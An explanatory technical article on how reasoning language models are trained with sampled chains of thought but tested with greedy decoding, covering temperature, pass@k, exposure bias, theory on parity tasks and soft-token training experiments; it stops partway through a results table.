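# Training reasoning models with sampled chains of thought and testing them with greedy decoding

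## How reasoning models choose tokens in training and in testing

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It produces this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, tested two decoding rules on the same weights of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model solved 71.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, when the rule chose the most probable token at every step, and 45.0% when the rule drew each token of the chain at random according to the model's probabilities.

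Developers usually train reasoning models on sampled chains of thought, but often test them with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Training under one decoding rule and testing under another is a decoding mismatch.

### From probabilities to tokens

At each step, the network outputs a list of real numbers called logits, one for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into a probability distribution over those tokens by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the idea that a model predicts the best next word, since picking a word from the distribution is a further decision, made with separate aims.

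Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, so the same probabilities always lead to the same text. Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

Most samplers reshape the distribution before drawing from it. The temperature, T, divides the logits before the softmax, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Odds of 2 to 1, for example, become 4 to 1 at T = 0.5, stay the same at T = 1, and become about 1.4 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0".

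At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being sampled. Truncation removes the unlikely ones. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Aboulalaâ gives the usual reason for truncating: if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model has to continue from it. Aboulalaâ adds that a single such token derails everything after it, which seems too strong a claim for reasoning. Llama still reached the right answer in 45% of its attempts at temperature 1, so either implausible tokens hold much less than 3% of the probability on arithmetic or many of them do no harm.

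In practice, developers combine these adjustments. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) gives the settings that the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, recommend for reasoning: temperature 0.6, then top-k with k = 20, then top-p with p = 0.95. The table shows an invented example with only three candidate tokens, so the top-k step removes none of them.

| Decoding rule | Token A | Token B | Token C |
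|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 73.2% | 23.1% | 3.7% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Token C drops out in the fourth row because A and B together have more than 95% of the probability after the temperature step. Without that step, they would have only 90%, and C would have stayed.

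Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution over tokens is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, and it rises with temperature.

### Greedy accuracy, sampled accuracy and pass@k

Greedy decoding gives one answer per problem, so greedy accuracy is the share of problems answered correctly. Under sampling, each problem has a success rate p, the chance that a sampled answer is right. Sampled accuracy is the average of p over the benchmark. Testers estimate it by drawing n answers to every problem and report it as mean@n, avg@n or sampled pass@1. The label "pass@1" on its own is ambiguous, since Butt and colleagues use it for greedy scores too.

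The greedy–sampled gap is a model's accuracy with greedy decoding minus its accuracy with sampling on the same problems. For Llama on GSM8K, the gap is 26.4 points.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Llama's pass@32 on GSM8K is 96.8%. If its success rate were 45% on every problem, 32 attempts would solve practically all of them, so the missing 3.2% suggests that the rate varies a good deal between problems. The model also has a real chance of sampling a correct answer on nearly every problem, including most of the 28.6% that it gets wrong with greedy decoding.

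### Learning by imitation and by reinforcement

A model can learn to reason by imitation. Developers collect problems with written solutions and adjust the weights so that each token of the solution becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise, as *RASFT* (2026) sets it out, is the sum over all tokens of

−log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem, y is the expert's solution and π is the model's probability. At the fiftieth token, for example, the model receives the problem and the expert's first forty-nine tokens, whatever it would have written itself, and training raises the probability of the expert's fiftieth. The model therefore always continues from a correct beginning. No decoding rule comes into it, because the model never has to pick a token.

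*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes that a model trained only to continue correct steps will continue from its own wrong step as if it were correct, until the whole argument fails. The amount of harm presumably depends on the training data, since written solutions that include false starts and corrections also give the model examples of recovery to imitate.

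In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own complete solutions, known as rollouts, and a program checks each final answer against the known result. Training then makes the tokens of successful rollouts more probable and the tokens of failed ones less probable. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without the imitation stage. They rewarded correct final answers and a set format but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

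Common training methods compare each rollout with others for the same problem. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University sampled 16 answers per problem and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They then calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer's tokens more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Butt and colleagues use a similar method, subtracting from each answer's reward the mean reward of the other 31 answers in a group of 32.

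If greedy decoding replaced sampling, the 16 answers would be identical and earn the same reward. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The same happens under sampling when a problem is so easy or so hard that all 16 answers are right or all are wrong. *DAPO* discards such problems and draws new ones until the batch is full. Sampled answers can also lose their variety as training proceeds. In *DAPO*'s first runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

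Butt and colleagues also trained models by adding noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, so the randomness does not have to come from the choice of tokens.

### Why testers prefer greedy decoding

Testing does not require varied outputs. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) say that models are usually tested with greedy decoding because reasoning problems typically have fixed answers, whereas variety is partly the aim of open-ended writing. On an arithmetic problem, sampling a token seems to add another chance of error.

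Testing with greedy decoding also takes less compute. *DAPO* ran its model 32 times on the AIME and averaged the results, which required 960 long answers for 30 problems. A greedy test requires only 30 answers. It also has no random seed, so a published greedy score looks reproducible.

Greedy decoding is only partly repeatable. In current reinforcement learning systems, one piece of software generates the rollouts and another computes the weight updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same weights. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference of this kind is enough to change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the text can then change too.

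### The greedy chain and the most probable chain

It is tempting to think of the greedy answer as the model's best guess, the chain to which it gives the highest probability. It need not be. Take a model whose chains have just two tokens, each of them a or b, with these probabilities:

| Chain | Probability |
|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 |
| ba | 0.30 |
| bb | 0.30 |

The two chains that start with b have a total probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding chooses b first. The second token is then equally likely to be a or b, and either choice gives a chain with probability 0.30. The most probable chain is ab, with probability 0.40, but greedy decoding cannot produce it after choosing b first.

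Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this failure search error in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) point out in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with length, which makes an exhaustive search for the most probable chain infeasible for long texts. Beam search is a compromise that extends several partial chains side by side and keeps the most probable ones, but it takes several times as much computation. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids search error because it doesn't try to find the most probable chain. It produces each chain with the probability the model assigns it, so ab turns up in 40% of runs.

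The most probable chain also may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that ba and bb both lead to 12, while ab leads to 15. The model then gives 12 a probability of 0.60, and greedy decoding produces that answer even though it misses the most probable chain. If 12 is correct, greedy accuracy on this problem is 100% and sampled accuracy is 60%. If 15 is correct, greedy accuracy is 0% and sampled accuracy is 40%.

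Real models often have many chains that lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues used this by sampling 40 chains per problem and taking the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. So on many problems, the greedy chain led to a wrong answer even though the right answer was the most common among the samples.

### Exposure bias and decoding mismatch

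Researchers worried about differences between training and generation before reasoning models existed. Ranzato and colleagues coined the term "exposure bias" for the situation where a model trained only on text from the data has to continue text it generated itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that an early mistake can lead the model into contexts that did not occur in training, where further mistakes become likely.

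The proposed remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly selects whether the model continues from the true previous token or from one it chose itself at each step of training. The share of its own tokens grows during training. In image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always continued from its own tokens, from the start of training, reached only 11.2, so a model apparently needs some competence before practice on its own output helps.

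Ranzato and colleagues went further by training a model with ordinary imitation and then using reinforcement learning on sequences sampled from it. With greedy decoding, the model beat the greedy baselines in summarisation, translation and captioning. Combining sampled training with greedy testing thus goes back at least to 2015. A current remedy for exposure bias is on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies the targets at each point the student reaches. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to heavily compressed models.

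Exposure bias concerns the author of the text that a model has to continue. Decoding mismatch concerns the way in which the model's own tokens were picked. Reinforcement learning deals with exposure bias, since every rollout is the model's own work, but it can leave a decoding mismatch in place. Consider a chain of 200 tokens in which the leading token has a probability of 0.95 at every step. Only about one rollout in 28,500 would follow the greedy path to the end. The others may still be close to it in substance, so the rarity of the exact greedy chain in training does not prove that the model is on unfamiliar ground when it follows that chain. (The similar phrase "training-inference mismatch" usually refers to the numerical differences between software engines.)

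Llama scores much higher with greedy decoding, but other models do not. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, the averages differ by at most 1.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned by imitating chains from DeepSeek's larger model, greedy scores are 12 to 18 points lower than sampled ones because the model repeats itself endlessly under greedy decoding. It is therefore unclear how switching to greedy decoding will change the score of a model trained with sampling, or what that change implies about the reasoning the model has learned.

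## What theory predicts when sampling is replaced by greedy decoding

Greedy decoding can perform much better or much worse than sampling. It helps when the most probable token is correct at every step, so that sampling only adds errors. It hurts when probability is split among several correct tokens, leaving a wrong token as the most probable one.

### Three small calculations

If a model gives one correct chain a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding must produce that chain. The chain's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so none can be smaller than the product, and each token in the chain must have a probability above 1/2 at its step. The other possible tokens at that step have a combined probability below 1/2, so greedy decoding always picks the token in the chain.

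*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that greedy decoding can miss the most probable chain when that chain's probability is 1/2 or less. The paper also claims that a model with such low confidence is certain to produce low-quality text under greedy decoding, but this does not follow. In the earlier example of a 200-token chain whose leading tokens each have a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding finds the most probable chain even though that chain's probability is far below 1/2.

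The guarantee rarely applies to long chains. A chain of 500 tokens has a probability above 1/2 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 99.86%. Below that level, finding the most probable chain can be very hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so an efficient method for all models is unlikely to exist. To approximate the most probable answer, they drew 50 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. This often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks.

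Aboulalaâ argues that the most probable chain is the wrong target, because aiming for it makes sense only if all other chains are equally bad. On a mathematics problem, the total probability of the chains that reach the right answer is what matters.

Greedy decoding can fail even when that total is high. Suppose the first token determines whether the answer is right. Three tokens that lead to the right answer have a probability of 0.233 each, perhaps because they begin three wordings of the same idea, and one token that leads to a wrong answer has 0.30. Sampled accuracy is 70%, but greedy decoding always picks the token that leads to the wrong answer and scores 0%. More tokens that lead to the right answer allow a larger gap. With nine of them, sampled accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 90% while greedy accuracy stays at 0%.

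The reverse happens when a long chain leaves many chances for an error. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 500 steps, and any other token ruins the answer, sampling at temperature 1 succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, while greedy decoding always succeeds. The table compares the two cases at several temperatures.

| Decoding rule | Three right openings against one wrong | 500 steps, right token at 0.99 |
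|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 66% | 79% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 20% | 100% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The 79% figure assumes that a single wrong token has the remaining 1% of probability at each step. If ten wrong tokens share that 1%, a temperature of 0.6 reduces each one's probability more strongly, and accuracy rises to 95%. Top-p truncation at 0.95 would remove the wrong tokens, because the right token's probability exceeds the cutoff by itself, and sampling would then match greedy decoding exactly.

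Real models can also recover from some slips. If half of the slips in the 500-step example were harmless, accuracy at temperature 1 would be about 8%. But even rare fatal slips can produce a large gap. For Llama on GSM8K, a 0.3% chance of a fatal slip per token over a 150-token chain would account for roughly the whole 26-point gap. This calculation is only an illustration, because it ignores the problems that sampling solves and greedy decoding gets wrong.

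### A task with a threshold

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) analyse a task in which a small change in the training data raises greedy accuracy from chance to perfect. The task is the parity problem. The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, which depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

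The training data contain long and short demonstrations. A long one gives the running product after each bit and then an end token. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, it reads +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, end. A short one gives only the final product, which is −1 in this example, and the end token. Let p be the share of long demonstrations.

Long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each new token requires just one multiplication. Short ones require the whole product in a single step, and researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples in d to learn this. A model trained by imitation therefore learns the two formats unequally. It writes a long, correct answer with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it writes a short answer that is no better than a coin toss. Its sampled accuracy is

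p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

Greedy accuracy depends on the first two tokens. A long answer always starts with a copy of the first bit, and a short guess matches that bit half the time, so the first token equals the first bit with probability (1 + p)/2. This is always above 1/2, so greedy decoding picks that bit.

The model then has to continue or stop. Of the probability (1 + p)/2 that led to this point, p came from long answers and (1 − p)/2 from short ones. Dividing by the total gives

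- continue with the next running product: 2p/(1 + p)
- stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p).

Greedy decoding continues when 2p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/3. In that case, it completes the whole calculation correctly. If p is below 1/3, it stops and outputs the first bit as the answer, which is right half the time.

| Share of long demonstrations, p | Probability of continuing | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy | Greedy–sampled gap |
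|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18% | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| 0.25 | 40% | 62.5% | 50% | −12.5 points |
| 0.32 | 48% | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| 0.34 | 51% | 67% | 100% | +33 points |
| 0.60 | 75% | 80% | 100% | +20 points |

Between p = 0.32 and p = 0.34 the model barely changes. Its sampled accuracy rises by one point, while its greedy accuracy doubles.

When p is below 1/3, each of the two possible short answers has a probability of (1 − p)/2, which is more than the long chain's p. Greedy decoding fails here because the most probable chains are guesses, not because of search error. The right answer still has a total probability above 1/2 whenever p is above zero, so a majority vote over enough samples would find it.

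In Theorem 1, Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for p below 3/4 in a simplified model, a series of linear predictors with one or two for each position. Their proof relies on the usual imitation loss being lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. They also show that the threshold of 1/3 applies more generally, to any logistic model that cannot represent the full product directly.

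### Crossing the threshold by reinforcement learning

Theorem 2 adds a simple form of reinforcement learning called STaR. In each round, the model samples answers, a checker discards the incorrect ones, and the model learns by imitating the rest. The checker in the theorem verifies every step of the chain of thought.

All the long answers survive this filter, but only half of the short ones do. Long answers therefore make up a share of

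p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

of the next round's training data. The odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), double each time, and greedy decoding succeeds once they exceed 1 to 2. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises the share to 0.40 and greedy accuracy goes from 50% to 100%. Starting from p = 0.10 takes three rounds.

| Round | Share of long answers | Odds | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
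|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 to 9 | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 4 to 9 | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 8 to 9 | 74% | 100% |

The sampled scores improve steadily throughout training, and more than half of the sampled answers are still short guesses when greedy accuracy reaches 100%. A tester with only greedy scores would conclude that the first two rounds achieved nothing and that the third taught the model to reason.

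Because the odds double each round, even very rare long demonstrations work. If 1% of the data are long, six rounds are enough. But greedy rollouts would stall the process, because below the threshold every answer would be short.

### Runs with transformers and Llama

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network used in current language models, from scratch on 50-bit inputs. After 50,000 updates on 256 examples each, models with a small p still scored at chance under greedy decoding, while sampled accuracy was (1 + p)/2 for every p. In a finer comparison on 25-bit inputs, the greedy threshold was about 1/3. These results match the theory even though a transformer is a much richer model than the linear predictors in the proof.

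Reinforcement learning from p = 0.25 raised greedy accuracy to 100% after a small number of examples, and the length of the answers grew from 1 token to 50. This worked with STaR, and with REINFORCE and GRPO, which also penalise below-average answers. It worked at several sampling temperatures during training, except that STaR became unstable at high temperature when only the final answer was rewarded. A garbled chain still ends on the right value about half the time, and STaR has no negative reward to make such chains less likely.

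Temperature mattered more when long demonstrations were rarer. At p = 0.10, all three methods succeeded at most temperatures when they started after 20,000 imitation updates. At p = 0.05, none was reliable from that starting point. When they started after 50,000 updates instead, all three succeeded more often if the sampling temperature was close to 1. Reinforcement learning could amplify the long chains only after the model had learned to write them correctly.

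Some variations move the threshold of 1/3. When 35% of the demonstrations skipped every other running product and only 10% were complete, greedy decoding still produced correct answers of medium length. On inputs of only 11 or 12 bits, some models eventually learned the product directly and gave correct short answers.

Errors in the demonstrations widen the accuracy gap between sampling and greedy decoding. Suppose that each running product has a 10% chance of being wrong and that later products build on the error. With 50 bits, a sampled long chain is no better than a guess, so sampled accuracy is almost exactly 50% at any p. But the correct next token is still the most probable one at each step of a long chain, so by the same calculation as before, greedy decoding of a perfectly calibrated model would be flawless for p above about 0.38. In the transformer runs with this much noise, imitation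 seemed to teach the models nothing about the answer, but reinforcement learning still produced accurate models with some combinations of algorithm and temperature. The noisy runs tolerated high sampling temperatures less well than the runs without noise.

The team also trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch to multiply numbers of 4, 5 or 7 digits. Long demonstrations included the steps of school multiplication, and short ones contained only the answer. The threshold was near 0.5, probably because all short answers begin with the same marker, so the two formats compete at the first token with probabilities p and 1 − p. In the parity task, half of the short guesses have already been eliminated when the model decides whether to stop, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. The threshold therefore depends on how the data are written.

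Below the threshold, greedy accuracy on multiplication stayed close to 0%, while in some runs sampled accuracy jumped to about p. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy from near zero to 100% in several settings, including 5-digit numbers with p = 0.25. A model that samples correct answers a quarter of the time already has the ability, though it looks new if one sees only the greedy scores. In the hardest setting, 7 digits with p = 0.10, the models never learned from the long demonstrations, and reinforcement learning failed too.

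Finally, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K after removing the chain of thought from 95% of the solutions. The model often wrote a stub, such as "reasoning process here", and then guessed. After fine-tuning alone, it scored below a version trained on complete solutions. Reinforcement learning with GRPO at temperature 1 quickly closed the gap, and answers became longer. The test scores are averages over four generated answers per question, which suggests the answers were sampled. The scores support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies rare good chains, but they do not test the sudden change in greedy accuracy.

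Several assumptions of the theory seem reasonable for real models. Imitation pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, and internet text contains both bare answers and worked solutions. The sharp threshold is less likely to appear in real models. In the parity task, each problem has exactly one long chain, which is always correct, and short answers are pure guesses. A real model can word a good solution in thousands of ways, makes mistakes in long chains, and can answer some problems correctly without working. Each problem would then have its own threshold, and a benchmark average would change more gradually. The Llama runs also kept improving beyond the version trained on complete solutions, probably by drawing on earlier training, which the theory leaves out.

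### Training with noise and deploying without it

Engineers in robotics and control face a similar mismatch. They often train a policy, the rule that chooses an agent's actions, with random noise in its actions and switch the noise off for deployment. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, prove how much this can change performance:

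|J_D − J_A| ≤ L √d σ.

J_D is the expected reward without noise, and J_A is the expected reward with it. d is the number of action dimensions, σ is the size of the noise, and L measures how strongly the reward responds to a change in the actions. If a robot has four motors, with L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two expected rewards differ by at most 0.2.

The best policy found with noise also falls short of the best policy without noise by at most twice this amount, 2L√d σ. Montenegro and colleagues construct a problem where the shortfall is at least 0.28 L√d σ, so a better analysis could not remove the dependence on noise.

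Less noise brings the rewards under sampling and greedy decoding closer together but slows learning. At a fixed noise level, halving the target error multiplies the upper bound on the number of training samples needed by about 8. Some error due to the noise always remains, and removing it requires shrinking the noise along with the target. Halving the target then multiplies the bound by about 128, or 32 under stricter smoothness assumptions.

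None of this transfers directly to language models, because the theorem requires actions that vary continuously, noise that averages to zero around the intended action, and rewards that change little when actions change little. Tokens are discrete, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the greedy token is not an average of the sampled ones. A smooth bound would fail badly on the parity task, where a tiny change in the weights near p = 1/3 moves greedy accuracy by 50 points.

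A weaker bound holds when decoding is greedy token by token. Let g be the probability of sampling the greedy chain on a given problem. If that chain is right, sampled accuracy is at least g, and if it is wrong, sampled accuracy is at most 1 − g. Either way, greedy and sampled accuracy differ by at most 1 − g. If g is 0.9, for example, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. For a long chain, g is usually so small that the bound allows almost any gap. The bound is more useful after training that concentrates the model's probability on a few chains.

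### Rewarding only the final answer

The checker in the STaR theorem verifies each step, whereas most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study final-answer rewards using a navigation task. The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate one-way paths of n points each, and names a starting point. The model writes points one at a time until it reaches the end of either path, and it earns a reward if that is the end of the path it started on. They prove, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, that no transformer of fixed depth can always give the answer in one step.

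High accuracy under sampling does not ensure that greedy decoding works here. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that usually steps backwards, sometimes steps forwards and almost never changes paths. Under sampling, it moves back and forth for a long time but nearly always reaches the correct end. Under greedy decoding, it would step backwards at every point that has a predecessor, so it would never reach that end.

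The main theorem shows that training leads to a better method for a transformer with a single simplified layer that starts with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards. If enough training examples start close to the end of a path, the probability of a correct forward step rises to at least 1 − ε in a training time at most proportional to n²/ε². The result also holds for starting points much further from the end than those examples.

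The theorem concerns sampled steps, but it also implies that greedy decoding follows the path without error, whatever its length, once ε is below 1/2. The correct next point then has more probability than all others combined. Sampling needs far more training. With a 10% chance of a wrong step, a sampled chain has only a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without error. Some chains still recover, because after a jump to a distant point they are equally likely to reach either end. Reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.01 multiplies the limit on training time by 1,600, but greedy decoding is perfectly accurate at both values.

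The assumptions imply that greedy decoding solves the task before reinforcement learning starts, provided that the paths are long enough. They require a forward step to be more likely than a backward step by a fixed margin, and only one point counts as a forward step. The model treats unrelated points alike, so its wrong jumps spread over roughly n points on the other path, and no single point gets a probability much above 1/n. With a margin of 0.1, the correct point is the most likely next step whenever the paths have more than 12 points. Sampling from the same model keeps jumping between the paths and reaches only about 50% accuracy from a distant start. In this setting, reinforcement learning makes sampling as reliable as greedy decoding already was.

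The same calculation implies that a greedy test would not reveal the failure in the paper's negative result. Without any examples that start reasonably close to the end, the model's sampled behaviour stays almost unchanged even if training time grows exponentially with n, but greedy decoding would still get a perfect score on long paths. This assumes that wrong jumps are spread evenly. A pretrained language model may well put most of its errors on one wrong token, and greedy decoding would then choose that token every time.

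Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested how easy training examples affect Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it to solve systems of arithmetic equations, with rewards for the final answer and format. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty. An even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10, which had no problems as hard as those in the test, gave 91.6%. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single sequence, the model first traced the sequence back from the question and then calculated the values forwards in 98 of 100 correct solutions.

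## Experiments that cross training methods with test-time decoding

One way to study decoding mismatch is to train copies of one model in several ways and test each copy under several decoding rules. Butt and colleagues did this in a study published in September 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They mainly wanted to know whether models can learn to reason with continuous inputs instead of words, but their results also show how training changes the gap between greedy and sampled decoding.

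### Hard, soft and fuzzy tokens

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In ordinary generation, the decoder picks one token and feeds its embedding back as the next input. Butt and colleagues call tokens chosen this way hard tokens.

A soft token is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and the network receives it as the next input in place of a single chosen token's embedding. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the next input is 0.6 times A's embedding plus 0.3 times B's plus 0.1 times C's, which is usually not the embedding of any token.

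A chain of soft tokens contains no randomness, so reinforcement learning has nothing to compare, just as with greedy rollouts. Butt and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise of size σ to each mixture h, and the network receives the noisy version h̃. The noise also gives each step a probability density, which the training method needs in order to make good steps more likely:

log π(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

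This value is highest when h equals h̃. Training moves the mixture towards the noisy input the network received if the answer's reward was above average, and away from it if the reward was below average.

The three training methods differ in how they produce the chain of thought:

- Hard training samples ordinary tokens at temperature 1.
- Soft training computes the mixture at temperature 0.5 and adds noise.
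- Fuzzy training computes the mixture at temperature 0.0001 and adds noise. So close to zero, a fuzzy token is practically the greedy token's embedding with noise on top.

The noise added to the inputs in fuzzy rollouts is somewhat smaller than a typical embedding. These rollouts differ from the greedy chain only when noise in earlier inputs changes which later token is most likely, whereas hard rollouts differ from it whenever the sampler draws any token other than the most likely one.

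### The design of the study

The six test settings use hard, soft and fuzzy tokens, each with and without randomness. "Hard greedy" is ordinary greedy decoding, and "hard sampled" is sampling at temperature 1. The soft and fuzzy settings either keep the noise or set it to zero. Every setting uses greedy decoding for the final answer, so the comparisons concern only the chain of thought.

Fuzzy decoding without noise is nearly the same procedure as hard greedy decoding, yet their scores for the same model and benchmark differ by up to 2.1 points. A difference of a point or two between settings therefore means little.

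The study used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. The training problems came from GSM8K, the harder competition set MATH, or DeepScaleR, a larger mathematics collection. Llama 3B was trained on each of the three, Llama 8B only on GSM8K, and Qwen only on MATH. The models were tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), and 675 problems from OlympiadBench, which is harder still.

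Each run had 4,000 steps, and each step used two problems with 32 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 100, a wrong answer in the required format earned 10, and anything else earned 0. Butt and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds.

Two choices limit what the results can show. Chains could have at most 512 tokens in testing, and at most 128 in training on GSM8K. When a chain reached the limit, the program inserted the phrase that introduces the final answer, forcing the model to answer at once. Butt and colleagues also used greedy validation scores to tune the learning rate and noise and to choose which checkpoint from each run to test. This may favour greedy decoding slightly, since a different checkpoint might have had the best sampled score.

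### How training changed the gap

The table gives results on GSM8K for Llama 3B after training on MATH.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Gap | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 45.0% | 26.4 points | 96.8% |
| Hard | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3 points | 96.7% |
| Fuzzy | 79.6% | 68.5% | 11.1 points | 97.6% |
| Soft | 76.8% | 70.7% | 6.1 points | 97.8% |

Hard training almost closed the gap between sampled and greedy accuracy, mainly by improving the sampled answers. It raised sampled accuracy by 34.7 points and greedy accuracy by 8.6, so its measured benefit was about four times as large under sampling.

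After hard training, the gap ranges from −0.6 to 3.3 points across the study's 15 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. After soft or fuzzy training, it ranges from 2.3 to 11.2 points. Fuzzy training on MATH reduced Llama 3B's gap on MATH-500 only slightly, from 12.8 points to 11.2.

The size of the initial gap depends heavily on the sampling temperature. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Llama 3B with a milder sampler (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 30) and, like Butt and colleagues, also trained it on DeepScaleR with ordinary discrete tokens.

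| Llama 3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, greedy (Butt and colleagues) | 71.4% | 38.0% |
| Untrained, temperature 1 (Butt and colleagues) | 45.0% | 25.2% |
| Untrained, temperature 0.6 (Zheng and colleagues) | 67.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard training, temperature 1 (Butt and colleagues) | 79.6% | 48.1% |
| Hard training, temperature 0.6 (Zheng and colleagues) | 79.6% | 48.3% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups used different length limits and training algorithms, but it suggests that most of the untrained model's gap is specific to temperature 1 and would not appear with ordinary deployment sampling settings. After hard training, the choice of temperature makes almost no difference.

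On GSM8K, hard training greatly raised average accuracy but barely changed pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. On MATH-500, it lowered pass@32 from 82.0% to 78.7%, a loss of about 16 problems, whereas fuzzy and soft training kept it at 81.5% and 82.2%. The two noisy methods apparently preserve more variety in the model's chains. This advantage is clear only for the Llama models. For Qwen on OlympiadBench, hard training had the highest pass@32, at 61.1%, compared with 60.7% for fuzzy and 58.5% for soft.

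### Why noisy training leaves the gap open

The full set of tests suggests an explanation. These are the accuracies of the same Llama 3B models on GSM8K under all six settings.

| Training | Hard greedy | Hard sampled | Fuzzy, no noise | Fuzzy, noise | Soft, no noise | Soft, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 45.0% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| Hard | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 78.6% |
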